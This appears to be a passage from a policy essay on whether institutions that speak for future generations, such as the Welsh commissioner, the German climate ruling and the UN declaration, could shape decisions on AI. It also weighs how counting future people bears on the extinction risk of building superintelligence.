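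Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law passed in 2015. The commissioner has a staff of about 20, according to AJBH, and can review how a public body makes decisions and recommend changes. A body that refuses must publish its reasons. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped a motorway scheme near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so it is hard to say how much her opposition mattered. The office has survived, perhaps because it can embarrass a government but has no power to block its decisions.

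### The German climate ruling

The German Constitutional Court has done more than any of these offices. In March 2021 it ruled on a climate law that set yearly emissions limits up to 2030 but had too little detail on what would follow. The judges held that postponing so much of the reduction would force such drastic cuts after 2030 that almost every freedom would be at risk. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to fix the law. Parliament did so within months and moved the target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

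The judges said that unborn people don't yet have basic rights of their own. The complainants won because they were young and would still be alive after 2030. But the judges also held that the state's constitutional duty to protect the natural foundations of life extends to future generations. When the science is uncertain, legislators must take account of reliable signs that serious or irreversible harm is possible.

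The Philippine Supreme Court had gone further in 1993, when it let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of unborn generations. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, lists both cases among the most high-profile of their kind.

Part of the German court's reasoning might apply to AI. Young people could argue that a government that lets developers race today is using up their freedom to decide later. The duty to heed signs of irreversible harm would be harder to apply, because it comes from a clause about the environment. People in Bangladesh and Nepal also joined the complaint, but the judges found that Germany had not violated its duties toward them. That finding would discourage foreigners from bringing similar complaints about AI.

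### The UN declaration

In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations without a vote. They promised to consider future generations in their decisions and to manage the risks of new technologies. The declaration is not legally binding, and it only notes a proposal for a special envoy for future generations. Governments will review their progress in 2028.

The clearest link between concern for future generations and action on AI is at the UN. Governments adopted the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact there on the same day, and the compact led to a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue. Neither can stop a developer, and neither specifically represents people not yet born.

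The national offices have even less power over AI developers. Israel's commission closed 16 years before ChatGPT was released. Wales's commissioner can advise a Welsh council about its chatbots but has no authority over Google DeepMind in London, and the Hungarian deputy can comment on a draft AI law. The German court can compel a legislature to act, but its ruling was about the climate.

### Does their number rule out every risk?

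As Häggström's calculations showed, counting future people makes even a tiny risk of extinction look enormous. The astronomer Carl Sagan's lower estimate was 500 trillion people over the next 10 million years. Even with that figure, a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction would mean 500,000 lives lost on average, so almost no risk could be acceptable.

The argument proves less than it seems to, because refusing one risk doesn't make the future safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 10 percent chance of dying out from other causes, such as engineered diseases, and that a successful superintelligence would cut this to 2 percent. If building it carried a 5 percent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of survival would be

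0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 93% with it, and 90% without it.

The same 500 trillion people are at stake either way, so on these figures their number is a reason to build. But suppose 50 years of research would first cut the risk of building to 1 percent, while other dangers added half a percent in the meantime. The chance of survival would then be 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 96.5 percent, and their number would be a reason to wait. A huge future makes the odds of survival matter far more than profits or cures, but it doesn't show whether taking a particular risk improves those odds.

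The very largest estimates are also a poor reason never to build advanced AI, because most of the people they count probably couldn't exist without it. Torres cites a figure of at least 10⁵⁸ future people, nearly all of them digital minds running on enormous computers. Some longtermists define humanity broadly enough to include such minds, so by their definition a machine that killed and replaced us might not cause human extinction.

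### Would they want the benefits sooner?

Most people not yet born would gain little from faster AI development, though its defenders can argue that they would presumably want cures and wealth as soon as possible. Someone born in 2100 will have a cancer cure whether researchers find it in 2035 or 2045. A ten-year delay mainly hurts people alive now and the roughly 1.3 billion children who would be born during it, some of whom would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Those children have a strong claim, but it belongs with the claims of living patients.

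For people not yet born, the worst that delaying advanced AI by ten years could do is make all progress arrive ten years late. If humanity lasts 10 million years, that is a loss of about a millionth of the future. By that estimate, the delay is worth it for them if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in a million.

The imagined gratitude of future people can't justify taking a risk of human extinction. Suppose a developer launches an AI system that has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, and the launch succeeds. People born afterwards will enjoy the medicines it makes possible, and because the launch affected who was conceived, most of them would not otherwise exist. They may well be grateful. If the launch causes extinction, nobody will be born afterwards to condemn it. Future people could therefore approve of every extinction risk that humanity survived, however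 reckless.

### What a trustee could decide

A trustee for people not yet born needs to know only that they can't decide anything if they don't exist, and can't decide much if machines they don't control run the world. She doesn't have to guess what people in 2200 will like. Her job could be to refuse, or at least delay, choices that later generations could not undo. Most decisions about AI, such as putting chatbots in schools, would fall outside that job because they can be reversed.

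The same test would apply to bans on superintelligence. A law that a later parliament can repeal leaves the choice open, but the trustee should object to a treaty that no government could ever leave or amend. She would also have to accept that refusing a risk can be more dangerous than accepting it, for instance if only an untested system could stop an approaching asteroid.

Governments could write such a trustee into the draft treaty of November 2025, so that its council could not lift a ban on superintelligence while she objected. Suppose that in 2045 scientists put the risk of extinction from building superintelligence at 1 percent. If another ten years of research would halve that risk, and other dangers would add only a 0.1 percent risk of extinction in the meantime, she should object. If the research had stalled, she should keep objecting only if humanity was more likely to survive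 without superintelligence. Dropping her objection would not authorise anyone to build it, because the people alive in 2045 would still have to decide whether to risk their own lives.
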